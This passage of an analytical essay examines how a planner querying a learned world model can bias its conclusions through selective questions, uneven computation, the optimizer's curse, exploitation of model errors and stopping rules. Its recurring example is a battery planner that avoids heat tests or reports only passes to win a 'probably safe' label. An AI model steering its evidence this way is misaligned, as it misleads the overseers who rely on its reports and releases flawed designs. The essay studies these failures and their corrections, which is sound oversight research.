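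To make this correction, the overseer has to know how the planner chooses. Grünwald and Halpern point out that people often don't know the relevant probabilities, and may not even be able to list everything a source could have said. Sometimes they realize they needed such a list only after hearing a report. A query log has the same limitation, because it doesn't record what the planner would have asked about a different design. An overseer who thinks a random draw and perfect avoidance are equally likely should put the probability of a flaw at 0.47 after eight clean answers. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes rules for updating when the selection mechanism is unknown.

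Selected evidence is still informative. The eight clean answers establish that the design works in those eight conditions. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* also warns against dismissing an unwelcome argument just because someone selected it. A commenter on the essay adds that selected evidence should lower one's confidence if it is weaker than one would expect from a capable advocate. If a planner could easily have reported eight clean answers and reports only two, the overseer has reason to worry.

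### Can a planner mislead itself?

The overseer is misled because he doesn't know how the planner chose its questions. The planner may know, which should make the planner harder to mislead. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that people who want to believe in God could make themselves more likely to believe by reading books by believers and avoiding books by atheists. Salow argues in *The Externalist’s Guide to Fishing for Compliments* that selective reading can't bias the evidence of someone who keeps the selection in mind.

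Salow calls an inquiry biased towards a claim if the investigator can expect it to increase the total evidence's support for that claim. Suppose someone who would like to doubt evolution reads a creationist book instead of a biology textbook. She expects the book to contain some facts that are hard for evolution to explain, so her present opinion should already allow for them. If they are less impressive than she expected, they count in favour of evolution. A juror who has heard only the prosecution is in a similar position, since he knew it would present the incriminating facts.

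By this argument, a battery planner that avoids the failing conditions and remembers doing so keeps its own estimate at 0.60. It may still receive a reward if the overseer treats the log as a random sample.

Salow sets aside cases in which the investigator loses information. For example, someone could ask a friend to tell him in a year that he is popular, knowing he will have forgotten the request by then. A planner that stores its answers but not its reasons for choosing the questions could mislead itself similarly. When it later adds up the evidence, it has the eight clean answers but no record that it was avoiding heat. The same thing can happen within a single decision if one component chooses the queries and another draws the conclusion. Salow also accepts that people usually give too little weight to how their evidence reached them, so Parfit's method may well change their beliefs by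 exploiting this mistake in their reasoning.

### Critics and fans of a professor

*Ideological Bayesians* (Dorst, 2024) uses a model to show how the bias can arise in people who update only on truths and don't intend to mislead. People can't take in everything in front of them, so they notice some features of a scene and miss others. In the model, a professor's comments are aggressive half the time and, independently, insightful half the time. Each listener answers only one question about each comment. The professor's critics always notice when a comment is aggressive. When it isn't, they notice only whether it is insightful.

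An aggressive comment therefore raises a critic's confidence that it was aggressive from 50% to 100%. After any other comment, the critic learns something about how insightful it was and stays at 50% on whether it was aggressive. The critics' average confidence that a comment was aggressive is 75%. They never accept a falsehood, but they interpret each answer as if they would have asked the same question whatever the professor had said.

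The bias disappears if the planner also updates on which question it asked. A critic who finds himself asking whether a comment was insightful can infer that it wasn't aggressive, because he would have noticed if it were.

| Comment | What the critic asks | Confidence that it was aggressive, from the answer alone | Confidence after also considering the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Was it aggressive? | 100% | 100% |
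| Not aggressive | Was it insightful? | 50% | 0% |
| Average | | 75% | 50% |

The professor's fans have the opposite habit. They always notice insight, and ask about aggression only when a comment isn't insightful. After 100 comments, the average critic thinks about 75 were aggressive, and the average fan thinks about 50 were. Dorst calls the professor "rather aggressive" if more than 55 are aggressive. In his simulation, a typical critic is more than 99% confident that the professor is rather aggressive, and a typical fan is about 10% confident, although both have heard the same comments.

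A weaker habit can also raise confidence. Suppose critics ask about aggression 90% of the time when a comment is aggressive and 50% of the time when it isn't, and otherwise ask about insight. Their average confidence that a comment is aggressive still rises from 50% to 60%. Critics who asked about insight should lower their confidence in aggression to 1/6, since they ask that question five times as often when a comment isn't aggressive. This correction returns the average to 50%. Dorst conjectures, but hasn't proved, that almost any correlation between the truth and the choice of question can produce similar results.

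He gives two reasons why real people may not make the correction. They are mostly unaware of their own habits of attention. They also can't attend to everything, and to notice a pattern in their attention they would have to ask another question, about how they responded to the evidence. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a reply to a different argument of his, points out that an agent with probabilities for every combination of facts and observations can't expect its beliefs to shift in a particular direction. It also accepts that the number of combinations grows exponentially, so real reasoners have to approximate.

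Dorst's critics choose a question after the comment has reached them, and a planner that starts with a coarse prediction similarly chooses its next request after seeing that prediction. Suppose it requests a prediction about overheating only if the first minute of charging looks cool, and otherwise requests one about charging speed. The overheating predictions it gets will be mostly favourable, and the lack of one is a bad sign. A planner with a complete log, unlike Dorst's critics, can look up which predictions it requested. But it also needs to know how often it would have requested each one if the design were safe and how often if it were flawed. If reward trained the habit into a network's weights, the planner can't work out these rates from the log alone.

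### When the questions also choose the training data

A world model stays accurate throughout such a search if the planner only requests predictions from it. The model may become inaccurate if the planner's choices also determine which real observations it learns from, as in Byrnes's example of someone who reads news stories about violent socialists. Insulating the model doesn't prevent a planner trained by reward from choosing those observations.

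Suppose the battery planner also orders laboratory tests, and the world model trains on the results. If one test in 1,000 involves heat, errors 100 times as large as usual on those tests will raise the model's average error by only about 10%. Training reduces the average error, so it may do little to correct those errors.

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example in which an agent almost never takes an action that leads to a region where every reward is negative. The world model learns next to nothing about this region and wrongly predicts a reward of 20 there, and this error barely affects its training loss. A planner that relies on the model then chooses that action every time and does worse than the agent that collected the data.

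An agent that keeps acting in the real world can correct some of these errors. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained agents on 31 tasks with DreamerV3, an earlier version of the Dreamer system. One agent collected its own data. Two others learned only from that agent's data, one of them in the same order. In a maze, the agent that collected its own data reached the goal and the other two failed. Those two had learned slightly different policies, which led them to places that appeared less often in the data. The median place on the successful agent's route appeared 650 times in the data, compared with 54.5 and 37 times for the other two.

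Chen and colleagues explain this as self-correction. An agent goes where its model predicts high reward, and if the prediction was too optimistic, the new data corrects it. But this repairs the model only in places the agent chooses to visit. A planner that avoids heat tests collects no data to correct its model's predictions about heat, whether they are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

Uncorrected errors can also make an option look worse than it is. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that if people collect more data on whatever has looked promising, the average result for each option tends to be too low. Suppose a design passes a test half the time, and the planner runs a second test only if the design passes the first. The recorded pass rate is 0 with probability 1/2, 0.5 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, which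 averages 0.375. This is below the true rate of 0.5 because a second test can lower a lucky first result, but an unlucky one is never retested. A model that learned from such averages would underrate the designs that the planner gave up on early.

Broader data leads to a better model even when the amount is the same. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) compared a world model trained on attempts by an early version of a robot policy, which still tried many different things, with one trained on attempts by the final version, which behaved more narrowly. Each model learned from 1,000 attempts, including failures, and the same 200 expert demonstrations. On new episodes from the whole range of policy versions, the model trained on the broader data made smaller errors on both tasks, however far ahead it had to predict.

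Some methods deliberately collect the data that a biased planner would avoid. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) describes an agent that simulates several courses of action, estimates how likely its world model is to be wrong about each, and carries out the one with the highest estimate. By contrast, *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) discusses "retargeting", in which training gives more weight to the actions that the planner tends to choose, so that the model is most accurate for those actions. This is useful if the planner searches fairly. If the planner has learned to avoid heat, though, retargeting would make the model relatively worse at predicting the effects of heat. An overseer who later requested a prediction about overheating directly from the model might then get a wrong one, even if the model would have predicted correctly when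 the planner first avoided requesting it.

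## Spending more computation on some plans than on others

A planner can query the world model about every plan but use far more computation on some plans than on others. This matters when predictions are noisy, as they can be even when the world model is accurate. Many world models predict by simulation, and each run produces one possible future. Suppose a battery design has a 10% chance of catching fire in a year of use, and the world model has this rate exactly right. If the planner runs 10 one-year simulations, the probability that none shows a fire is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. With 100 simulations, that probability is about 0.00003.

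The typical error of an average falls with the square root of the number of runs, so halving the error takes four times the computation. A planner with many candidate plans doesn't have enough computation to do that for all of them, so it has to decide which estimates need to be precise.

### What one more run is worth

The usual way to make this choice comes from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who formulated it for game-playing programs around 1991. The value of a computation is the improvement it can be expected to bring to the final decision, minus its cost. If the planner will act straight after the computation, this is

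value = E[best expected payoff after the result] − best expected payoff now − cost.

In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) trace the idea back to the 1960s, when I. J. Good and others proposed using it to control search in chess. In *Search as Computation Allocation*, Tuisov (2026) proves that a computation's value is never negative before the penalty for computing is subtracted, since the planner could always ignore the result. Like Good's theorem, this assumes that a computation affects the payoff only through the decision and the penalty.

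The value of examining a plan depends on the other plans available, as an example from Hay and colleagues shows. Plan A is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and plan B is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. A third plan has a known value. The planner can learn exactly what A or B is worth, but each examination reduces its total utility by 0.2.

If the known plan is worth 0, B has the highest expected value, 1. Learning B's value wouldn't change the decision, because even at 0.25 B beats what the planner expects from the others. Learning A's value raises the expected payoff to 1.25, because A is worth 1.5 half of the time. If the known plan is worth 1 instead, learning B's value raises the expected payoff to 1.375, because the planner can switch to the known plan if B is worth only 0.25. B is now the better plan to examine, even though only the known plan's value has changed.

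The same calculation shows why a planner should usually spend more computation on promising plans. Suppose the leading plan has an estimated value of 10, and the error in each plan's estimate has a standard deviation of 1. Learning the exact value of a rival estimated at 9 would improve the expected payoff by 0.083. For a rival estimated at 7, the improvement would be 0.0004, about 200 times less, because that plan will almost never be the best.

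Checking the leading plan is as valuable as checking a runner-up estimated at 9, because the planner would switch to the runner-up if the leading plan turned out to be worth only 8. The value of a computation therefore doesn't justify examining rival plans closely while leaving the leading plan unchecked.

Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use for Go, puts most of its effort into promising moves. It builds a tree of possible moves and simulates games from the tree's branches. In the version called UCT, the program picks the move with the largest

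average result + C × √(ln N / n),

where n is the number of simulations of that move so far, N is the total for all moves at that point, and C is a constant. Moves that do well get more simulations. The second term grows for a neglected move, so the search eventually comes back to it.

Hay and colleagues think UCT simulates weak-looking moves too rarely. Its formula was designed for a gambler choosing among slot machines, who loses money on every bad pull. A planner has less reason to avoid bad moves, because simulating one takes no more computation than simulating a good one. In Go, the rules Hay and colleagues derived from the value of computation did better than the slot-machine rules. A program can therefore spend too much computation on plans that look good because its designers borrowed a formula from a different problem.

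### An unbiased planner that looks only for good news

Uneven effort can look much worse than this and still be right. *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention* (Che and Mierendorff, 2018) analyses a decision-maker who has two possible actions and can look for conclusive evidence in favor of either. Its simplest example applies to the battery if the planner scores 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. A search for proof of safety succeeds with probability 0.85 if the design is safe, and a search for a flaw succeeds with the same probability if there is one. Neither succeeds otherwise. Each search subtracts 0.125 from the score.

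Suppose the planner starts 70% confident that the design is safe. If it has time for only one search, it should look for a flaw and release the design unless it finds one. That decision is right 95.5% of the time, and its expected payoff is 0.785 after a deduction for the search. Looking for proof of safety has an expected payoff of only 0.665, because the planner would hold back a safe design whenever the search failed to find that proof.

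With time for two searches, the best strategy is to look for proof that the design is safe and, if the first search finds none, to look for it again. This strategy is worth 0.793. A planner with no preference for either answer would follow it, and the first failed search would lower its confidence in the design from 0.70 to 0.26. The log may therefore show two searches for proof of safety and none for a flaw, which looks like wishful thinking, even when the planner has no such preference.

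A planner that starts out 90% confident should look for a flaw once and then act. In the general model, when searching takes little effort, fairly confident decision-makers look for evidence against their view, and uncertain ones look for evidence in favor of whatever currently seems more likely. The uncertain ones keep searching until they find conclusive evidence, so they take longer but make no mistakes.

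To detect bias, an overseer therefore has to compare the planner's effort with what that effort was worth, given the prior and how bad mistakes would be. Counting how many searches went each way isn't enough.

### Running only the failures again

A planner can also decide how much to check a result after seeing it. Suppose a simulated verdict is wrong 10% of the time, for safe and flawed designs alike, and that errors in separate runs are independent. The planner accepts every pass, but it runs each failure again and goes by the second verdict. (People often scrutinise unwelcome evidence in a similar way.) A flawed design can now pass at either attempt, so it passes with probability

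0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19.

A safe design fails the check only if both verdicts are wrong, which has probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. The extra checking has therefore cut the error rate for safe designs from 0.10 to 0.01, but nearly doubled it for unsafe ones.

The table compares this rule with others, using the same prior (0.40) and payoffs (10 for releasing a safe design, −20 for a flawed one) as before. It doesn't account for the computation the runs use.

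| What the planner runs again | Flawed designs that pass | Safe designs that fail | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 10% | 2.40 |
| Failures only | 19% | 1% | 1.68 |
| Passes only | 1% | 19% | 3.12 |
| Everything, best of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 3.55 |

Running the failures again is worse than running nothing again. The two verdicts are equally strong, so a failure followed by a pass should return the probability of safety to its starting value of 0.40, which is too low for a release. A second run after a failure therefore can't justify a release, and it does harm because the planner discards the first verdict and acts on the second alone. The passes are worth checking, because a pass raises the probability to 0.86, and a failure on the second run would bring it back to 0.40 and prevent a release.

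If the prior is 0.90, it makes sense to rerun failures instead of passes. A pass followed by a failure leaves the probability at 0.90, which still justifies a release, so rerunning a pass is pointless. A failure lowers the probability to 0.50, and a pass on the second run restores it to 0.90. Rerunning a failure is then worth 3.5 on average. Scientists do something similar when they suspect the equipment after a very surprising reading. The practice becomes biased when the planner reruns failures because they are unwelcome, regardless of how plausible they are.

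An overseer who sees only the final verdicts will take a pass to mean that the design is safe with probability 0.86, when the correct figure under the failures-only rule is 0.78. If he sees every run, he can calculate it himself.

### The best of ten worthless plans

A planner can overestimate the plan it picks even if it uses the same number of runs to estimate every plan. For example, ten plans might all be worth 0, with unbiased estimates that have a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is 1.54 on average.

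Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect. It needs no motive, only noise and a choice of the best-looking option, and it grows with the number of options:

| Number of plans, all worth 0 | Average estimate for the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The plans don't have to be equally good. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof for the general case. Call the plan with the highest estimate k and the plan that is truly best m. Then

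true value of k − estimate of k ≤ true value of k − estimate of m ≤ true value of m − estimate of m.

The first step holds because k has the higher estimate, and the second because m has the higher true value. The last expression averages zero because the estimate of m is unbiased. The first expression therefore averages zero or less, and its average is negative whenever the planner has some chance of picking the wrong plan.

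The disappointment shrinks when one plan is clearly better than the others, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their original figures came from a faulty simulation, which they corrected a year later (Smith and Winkler 2007). With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the planner picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the value of its choice by 0.54 on average, not 0.22 as first reported. When the true values are three standard deviations apart, the average overestimate is 0.07.

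*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that if all ten plans are worth 0, the planner loses nothing by choosing any of them. The harm comes when it compares the highest estimate with an option outside the ten. If that option is reliably worth 1, there is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten plans will look better, and the planner will then give up 1 to get 0.

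The curse doesn't break the rule behind conservation of expected evidence, although a commenter on the post was puzzled because it seemed to. The rule applies to posteriors, and a raw estimate isn't one. A planner that knew all ten plans were worth 0 would still expect the winner to be worth 0, however good its simulated runs looked.

A motivated planner can also easily use the curse to favor one kind of plan. Suppose it tries ten variants of the kind it favors and only one of the alternative, and all eleven are equally good. Each has the same chance of getting the highest estimate, so a plan of the favored kind wins with probability 10/11. The planner has run the same test on every plan, and an overseer who checks the estimates one by one will find no bias in any of them.

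This may seem to conflict with the earlier example of a design that gets a second test only if it passes the first, whose recorded pass rate is too low on average. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, separate the two effects. Under fairly general conditions, the bias in the average result recorded for any particular option is

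− Cov(average result, number of runs) / expected number of runs.

In the example this is −0.1875/1.5 = −0.125, which matches the shortfall found there. Choosing the plan with the highest estimate tends to bias that plan's estimate upward, so a planner can underrate most of the plans in its records and still overrate the one it recommends.

### How a wide search finds a model's mistakes

Noise averages out over many runs, but a learned world model can also overrate a particular plan every time. Running the query again doesn't correct this error, and some predictors, including the one in V-JEPA 2, return the same answer each time.

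Even when such errors are rare, they can make up most of the results of a wide search. Suppose a planner is searching for a safe battery that charges in five minutes, and only 10 of 10,000 possible designs qualify. The world model correctly approves all 10, but it also wrongly approves 0.1% of the others, which is about 10 more. About half of the approved designs are therefore mistakes, even though the model judges 99.9% of all designs correctly. If only one design met a harder target, about ten of the eleven approved designs would be mistakes at the same error rate.

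*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if it ranks one policy (a rule for choosing actions) above another when the real environment ranks them the other way round. On large sets of policies, such as those whose action probabilities can vary continuously, essentially every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies correctly or rates them all the same. The theorem shows that such a pair of policies exists, but not that a planner will find the pair or lose much by it. The paper also defines a looser kind of exploitation and works out how far ahead a planner can look without any risk of it.

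*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurements of how much a search exploits prediction errors in practice. The planner it studies steers a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. It starts from random plans and repeatedly adjusts them in whatever direction lowers the predicted distance to the goal. At each of 300 points in the maze, the researchers ran several plans from the same simulator state and compared the predicted distances with the real ones. The real distance exceeded the predicted one by an average of 1.9 for movements recorded in the training data and 17.4 for plans produced by the search, with the same frozen world model in both cases.

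The model also lost its ability to compare plans when those plans came from the search. It picked the best of eight recorded movements 27% of the time, about twice the rate of chance, but the best of eight search results only 12% of the time, which is no better than chance. The search had already removed the plans that the model correctly rated as bad, and the remaining plans differed mainly in how much the model overrated them.

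Still, the plan that the model selected from the search results ended closer to the goal than the one it selected from the recorded movements, with an average error of 24.3 against 30.1. In a larger set of 720 states, the first 10 adjustments reduced the real error from 25.3 to 23.0, but after 90 adjustments it was 23.4, even though the predicted error had kept falling. Liu and colleagues got a lower error, 20.2, by training a separate network to propose 100 plans suited to the goal and using the world model only to choose among them.

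Tian and colleagues observed the same change as their planner searched for a way through a door between two rooms. After 10 rounds, the difference in real cost between two candidates was 85% of the difference in predicted cost. After 20 rounds it was only 44%, so the planner's choices depended mostly on the model's errors. Tripling the number of candidates made no significant difference, but doubling the number of rounds lowered the final plan's success rate from 39% to 28%.

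Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan in the same search had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8% of such problems, and in two of those six it failed on none.

Other experiments also found little exploitation. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners on the same models and found that all of them overestimated their returns by similar amounts, between 2.05 and 2.19 at the shortest planning horizon. Combining a stronger optimiser with random sampling showed no sign of exploiting the model more than sampling alone. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task in which a two-jointed arm has to swing upright. The paper suggests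 that the errors stayed small because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. A planner that recommends a battery design for mass production cannot replan after each step.

Reinforcement learning can teach a planner to exploit errors in its world model. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner trained inside a frozen world model to move a cube with a robot arm. The model sometimes predicted that the cube would attach itself to the arm after a missed grasp. The planner could earn reward for such grasps in training, but they failed when it was tested. It had learned to use the world model's mistakes even though the model was fully insulated from reward.

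### Shrinking the estimates and testing the winner again

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior. If the values of such plans average m and vary with a standard deviation of τ, and the noise in an estimate has a standard deviation of σ, then under the usual bell-curve assumptions the corrected estimate is

m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − m).

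This moves every estimate towards the average, and the noisiest ones move furthest. Suppose m is 0 and τ and σ are both 1. Among ten plans, the one with the highest estimate then has an average estimate of 2.18 but an average true value of 1.09. The formula halves the estimate, which makes it correct on average.

The correction matters most when the planner has divided its computation unevenly. Suppose a quick look at plan A gave an estimate of 3 with a noise level of 2, and a long examination of plan B gave 1.5 with a noise level of 0.5. The corrected values are 0.6 for A and 1.2 for B, so the planner should choose B. A planner that compares the raw estimates will tend to favor the plans it has examined least, if it has considered enough plans.

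The result depends on how accurate the prior is. If the planner believes that τ is 2 when it is really 1, it will expect 1.74 from the winner and get 1.09. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* notes that people's priors are generally wider than they should be, so some of the curse remains. A planner could also bring the bias back by assuming a higher average for the kind of plan it favors.

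The other standard correction is to choose a plan with one set of runs and estimate its value with another. The new runs had no part in the choice, so their errors are as likely to be low as high. Only the chosen plan needs new runs. With ten plans and 100 runs each, another 100 runs add only a tenth to the computation. But the planner has to accept the new estimate. If it keeps retesting other plans until one scores well again, it is again selecting partly for high errors, and its final estimate will tend to be too high.

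If the number of runs is fixed, setting some aside for the second estimate leaves fewer for choosing a plan. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared corrections for experiments that test several treatments and adopt the best. Methods that separate choosing from estimating removed the bias best when the treatments were about equally good. When one was much better than the others, the uncorrected estimate did best, because there was little bias to remove and correcting it added noise. Berman et al. recommend choosing the treatment using all the data, without a correction.

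Fresh samples also fail when both estimates share the same error. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They designed the simulation so that no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method, which uses a model's predictions to estimate the benefit of a new assignment, still gave an estimated gain in employment of around 60%. They also show, in a theoretical example, that false gains can arise even when one model chooses the policy and another, trained on different data, evaluates it. Both models can be accurate on past cases and still err in the same direction on the unusual cases that the new policy creates.

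A planner that queries the same world model again therefore doesn't get a fresh sample of the model's errors. Using several models may not be enough either. Tian and colleagues penalised plans on which five versions of the predictor disagreed, which raised the success rate in the two-room task from 39% to 61%. The remaining failures may be partly due to errors that all five versions had learned from the same faulty labels. The success rate was higher, at 76%, with a different check. For this, they trained a small network to infer the overall movement between two successive predicted states, and penalised plans whose actual movements didn't match.

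The most direct correction is to try the plans in reality. Researchers ran the cube-moving planner, recorded what happened, including the failures, trained the world model on the recordings, then retrained the planner. On the harder version of the task, success rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one world model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. False predictions about missed grasps became much less common in the first model. But this corrects the model only in situations the old planner reached, and the researchers leave open when the exploitation will recur.

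## Deciding when to stop searching

A planner that asks fair questions and examines every plan equally closely can still favour one conclusion through its stopping rule, which decides when a search ends. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation*, named two ways this can happen. In motivated stopping, someone ends a search because the current best answer suits them. In motivated continuation, they keep searching or put off judgement because they dislike the current best answer.

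His example of continuation is the statistician R. A. Fisher, who insisted that nobody had shown that smoking causes lung cancer. Fisher smoked and was a paid consultant to tobacco firms, so he had reasons to want more evidence before anyone drew a conclusion. Delay can be profitable whatever the evidence eventually shows, since a ten-year study gives a tobacco firm ten more years of sales even if it finds that smoking causes cancer.

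Yudkowsky suggests being suspicious when someone stops at a comfortable conclusion although more evidence would be quick and easy to get, or when someone dislikes where the evidence is pointing and asks for more of a kind that takes a lot of time and effort to get. Neither sign proves that the search is biased. A planner should stop if further queries couldn't change its decision, however easy they are.

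### An estimate of pi that was too good

In 1901 the Italian mathematician Mario Lazzarini reported an estimate of π that he had made by tossing a needle onto a surface ruled with parallel lines. If the needle has length L and the lines are a larger distance d apart, it crosses a line with probability 2L/(πd). Counting crossings therefore gives an estimate:

π ≈ (2L/d) × (number of tosses / number of crossings).

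Lazzarini's needle was 25 mm long and his lines were 30 mm apart. He reported 1,808 crossings in 3,408 tosses, which gives an estimate for π of 3.1415929. This is correct to six decimal places, whereas an estimate from that many tosses typically misses by about 0.05. Lototsky (2023), in *Some famous, but advanced, problems in probability*, compares Lazzarini's result with that of the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf, who made 5,000 tosses around 1850 and got 3.1596.

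Lazzarini's result is exactly 355/113, a fraction mathematicians already knew to be very close to π. With his needle, 213 tosses give this fraction if there are exactly 113 crossings, and so does any equal multiple of both numbers. His figures are 16 times these numbers. Lototsky thinks he most probably tossed the needle in batches of 213, checked the total after each batch and stopped when it was exactly right. The University of Seville's *Lazzarini and Buffon's needle* points out that one more crossing would have given him 3.140 and one fewer 3.143.

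If Lazzarini had decided on 3,408 tosses in advance, he would have had a 1.4% chance of getting exactly 1,808 crossings. Checking after each of 16 batches gave him about a 29% chance of hitting the fraction at least once. He may not have tossed the needle at all. Badger (1994) collected evidence against the experiment, and the intermediate totals Lazzarini reported are suspiciously close to what theory predicts.

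Even if every toss was genuine, someone who knew nothing else about π and updated correctly on the 3,408 tosses would conclude only that it is probably within about 0.05 of 3.14. The stopping rule brought the estimate close to the true value but didn't make the evidence more precise.

### What a stopping rule can do to correct beliefs

Suppose a company calls a battery design "probably safe" once its probability of being safe reaches 0.60, and the planner is rewarded for getting this label. The prior is 0.40, as before. The planner runs small tests one at a time, records every result and updates on it correctly. It stops if the probability reaches h = 0.60 and gives up if it falls to l = 0.01.

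By conservation of expected evidence, the final probabilities average to the prior. If q is the chance of ending at h, then

p = q × h + (1 − q) × l,

and therefore

q = (p − l) / (h − l) = 0.39 / 0.59 ≈ 0.66.

The formula assumes that the search always ends, and that each test changes the probability too little to jump past h or l. Brocas and Carrillo (2005), in *A Theory of Influence*, derive it and also give the chance of reaching h for each kind of design:

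chance if the design is safe = q × h / p ≈ 0.99

chance if it is flawed = q × (1 − h) / (1 − p) ≈ 0.44

Of 1,000 designs, 400 are safe and 600 are flawed. About 397 of the safe designs and 264 of the flawed ones get the label, so 40% of the 661 labeled designs are flawed. If the planner found out the truth about every design, only the 400 safe ones would get the label.

Suppose, for example, that 60% of safe designs and 40% of flawed ones pass each test, independently of the other tests. Two more passes than failures raise the probability that a design is safe from 0.40 to 0.60, but it takes eleven more failures than passes to bring it below 0.01. It therefore takes much less good luck than bad luck to end the search. The search takes about 20 tests on average, but 24% of searches end after the first two.

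Better tests shorten the search but don't make it fairer. If 69% of safe designs and 31% of flawed ones pass each test, the planner needs only five or six tests on average, but it still has a 66% chance of getting the label. Brocas and Carrillo explain that a more informative signal is right more often but moves the probability further when it is wrong, and these two effects cancel.

The bias comes from the difference between the two stopping points. A planner that required equally strong evidence either way, stopping only at 0.01 or 0.99, would reach 0.99 in 40% of cases and approve fewer than 1% of flawed designs.

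The planner's final beliefs are calibrated, so 60% of the designs it leaves at 0.60 are safe. An auditor who compared its probabilities with later outcomes would find nothing wrong. The result still suits the planner, because the company acts on whether the probability has reached 0.60, and the planner has arranged for this to happen often. Its many small gains in confidence and fewer large losses average out to the prior, but the company treats a large loss no worse than a small one.

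### How far stopping can go

Lowering l raises the planner's chance of reaching h, but never above p/h, which is two thirds in this example. This limit holds for steps of any size. If a search ends at h or higher with probability q, those cases contribute at least q × h to the average of the final probabilities. The other cases contribute at least zero, and the average is p. So q × h is at most p, which means q is at most p/h.

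The same argument applies to every other way of directing a search, including choosing which tests to run and how to divide computation, as long as the planner updates correctly on everything it learns. The table shows the upper limit for a prior of 0.40.

| Probability of safety required | Highest possible chance of reaching it | Share of flawed designs that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 80% | 67% |
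| 0.60 | 67% | 44% |
| 2/3 | 60% | 33% |
| 0.80 | 50% | 17% |
| 0.90 | 44% | 7% |
| 0.99 | 40% | 0.7% |

The planner can therefore gain a great deal from its stopping rule when the standard is just above the prior, but little when the standard is demanding.

The statistician L. J. Savage gave a similar limit in a discussion recorded in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962). An urn contains either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. Someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back, intending to stop only when the evidence favours "mostly red" by a factor of at least 10. Each red ball multiplies the odds by three and each black one divides them by three, so he needs three more reds than blacks. If the urn is mostly black, the probability that he never reaches that lead is 26/27, even with unlimited draws.

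The chance that the evidence will ever favour a false claim by a factor of k is at most 1/k. Raising the probability of safety from 0.40 to 0.60 multiplies the odds by 2.25, so the bound is 1/2.25, or 44%, which is the table's figure for flawed designs.

*Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1996) proves a theorem that gives conditions under which a Bayesian cannot design an experiment that is certain to raise the probability of a chosen hypothesis. In the simple case, this is impossible because the chance of raising the probability from a prior p to a higher value h is at most p/h, which is less than 1.

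Their theorem assumes countable additivity, which requires the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive possibilities to add up to the probability that one of them is true. Suppose someone violates this by considering every whole number equally likely, so that each has probability zero even though one of them has to come up. Two are drawn independently. Before looking, he gives the second number an even chance of being the larger. But whatever the first number is, only finitely many numbers are smaller and infinitely many are larger, so he knows in advance that seeing it will make him certain the second is larger.

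A planner with ordinary probabilities over a finite list of possibilities can't get into this position. But statisticians often find it convenient to use "improper" priors, which spread belief evenly over an infinite range. Kadane and colleagues use one to show how their result can fail.

They also consider an onlooker who agrees with the investigator about what each result means but starts from a different prior. Suppose he gives the battery design only a 0.20 probability of being safe. He expects the planner's own probability to reach 0.60 about 55% of the time. When it does, his rises only to 0.36, so the planner can't be sure of convincing him either.

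### Hearing only that the design passed

All this assumes that whoever draws the conclusion knows about the failed tests. Suppose the planner uses the test from the first example, which 80% of safe designs and 30% of flawed ones pass. It runs the test until the design passes, up to three times, and the results are independent given whether the design is safe or flawed. It then truthfully reports that the design passed.

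An overseer who assumes there was only one test will put the probability of safety at 0.64. If he knows the planner's rule but not how many tests it ran, he should put it at 0.50, because 99% of safe designs and 66% of flawed ones pass at least one of three tests. If he sees a full log of two failures followed by a pass, he should put it at 0.13.

With no limit on attempts, every design eventually passes, so a report of a pass is uninformative and the probability should stay at 0.40. The ceiling protects someone who updates on all the results or knows the rule behind the report, but not someone who hears only of the pass and misunderstands how it came about.

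### Should the stopping rule change anyone's mind?

An overseer with the full log may still seem to have reason to discount the evidence if the planner stopped when it got a favorable result. Statisticians have argued for decades about whether this kind of stopping rule matters. *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions* (Gandenberger, 2018) illustrates the dispute with two imaginary scientists who test the same drug. Mammona owns shares in the manufacturer and treats patients until the results look good enough or her money runs out. Charis cares only about whether the drug works and fixes the number of patients in advance. By chance, they treat the same patients and get the same outcomes.

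Identical results from identical patients seem to be the same evidence about the drug, though a regulator might trust Mammona's results less because her method is more likely to make a useless drug look good.

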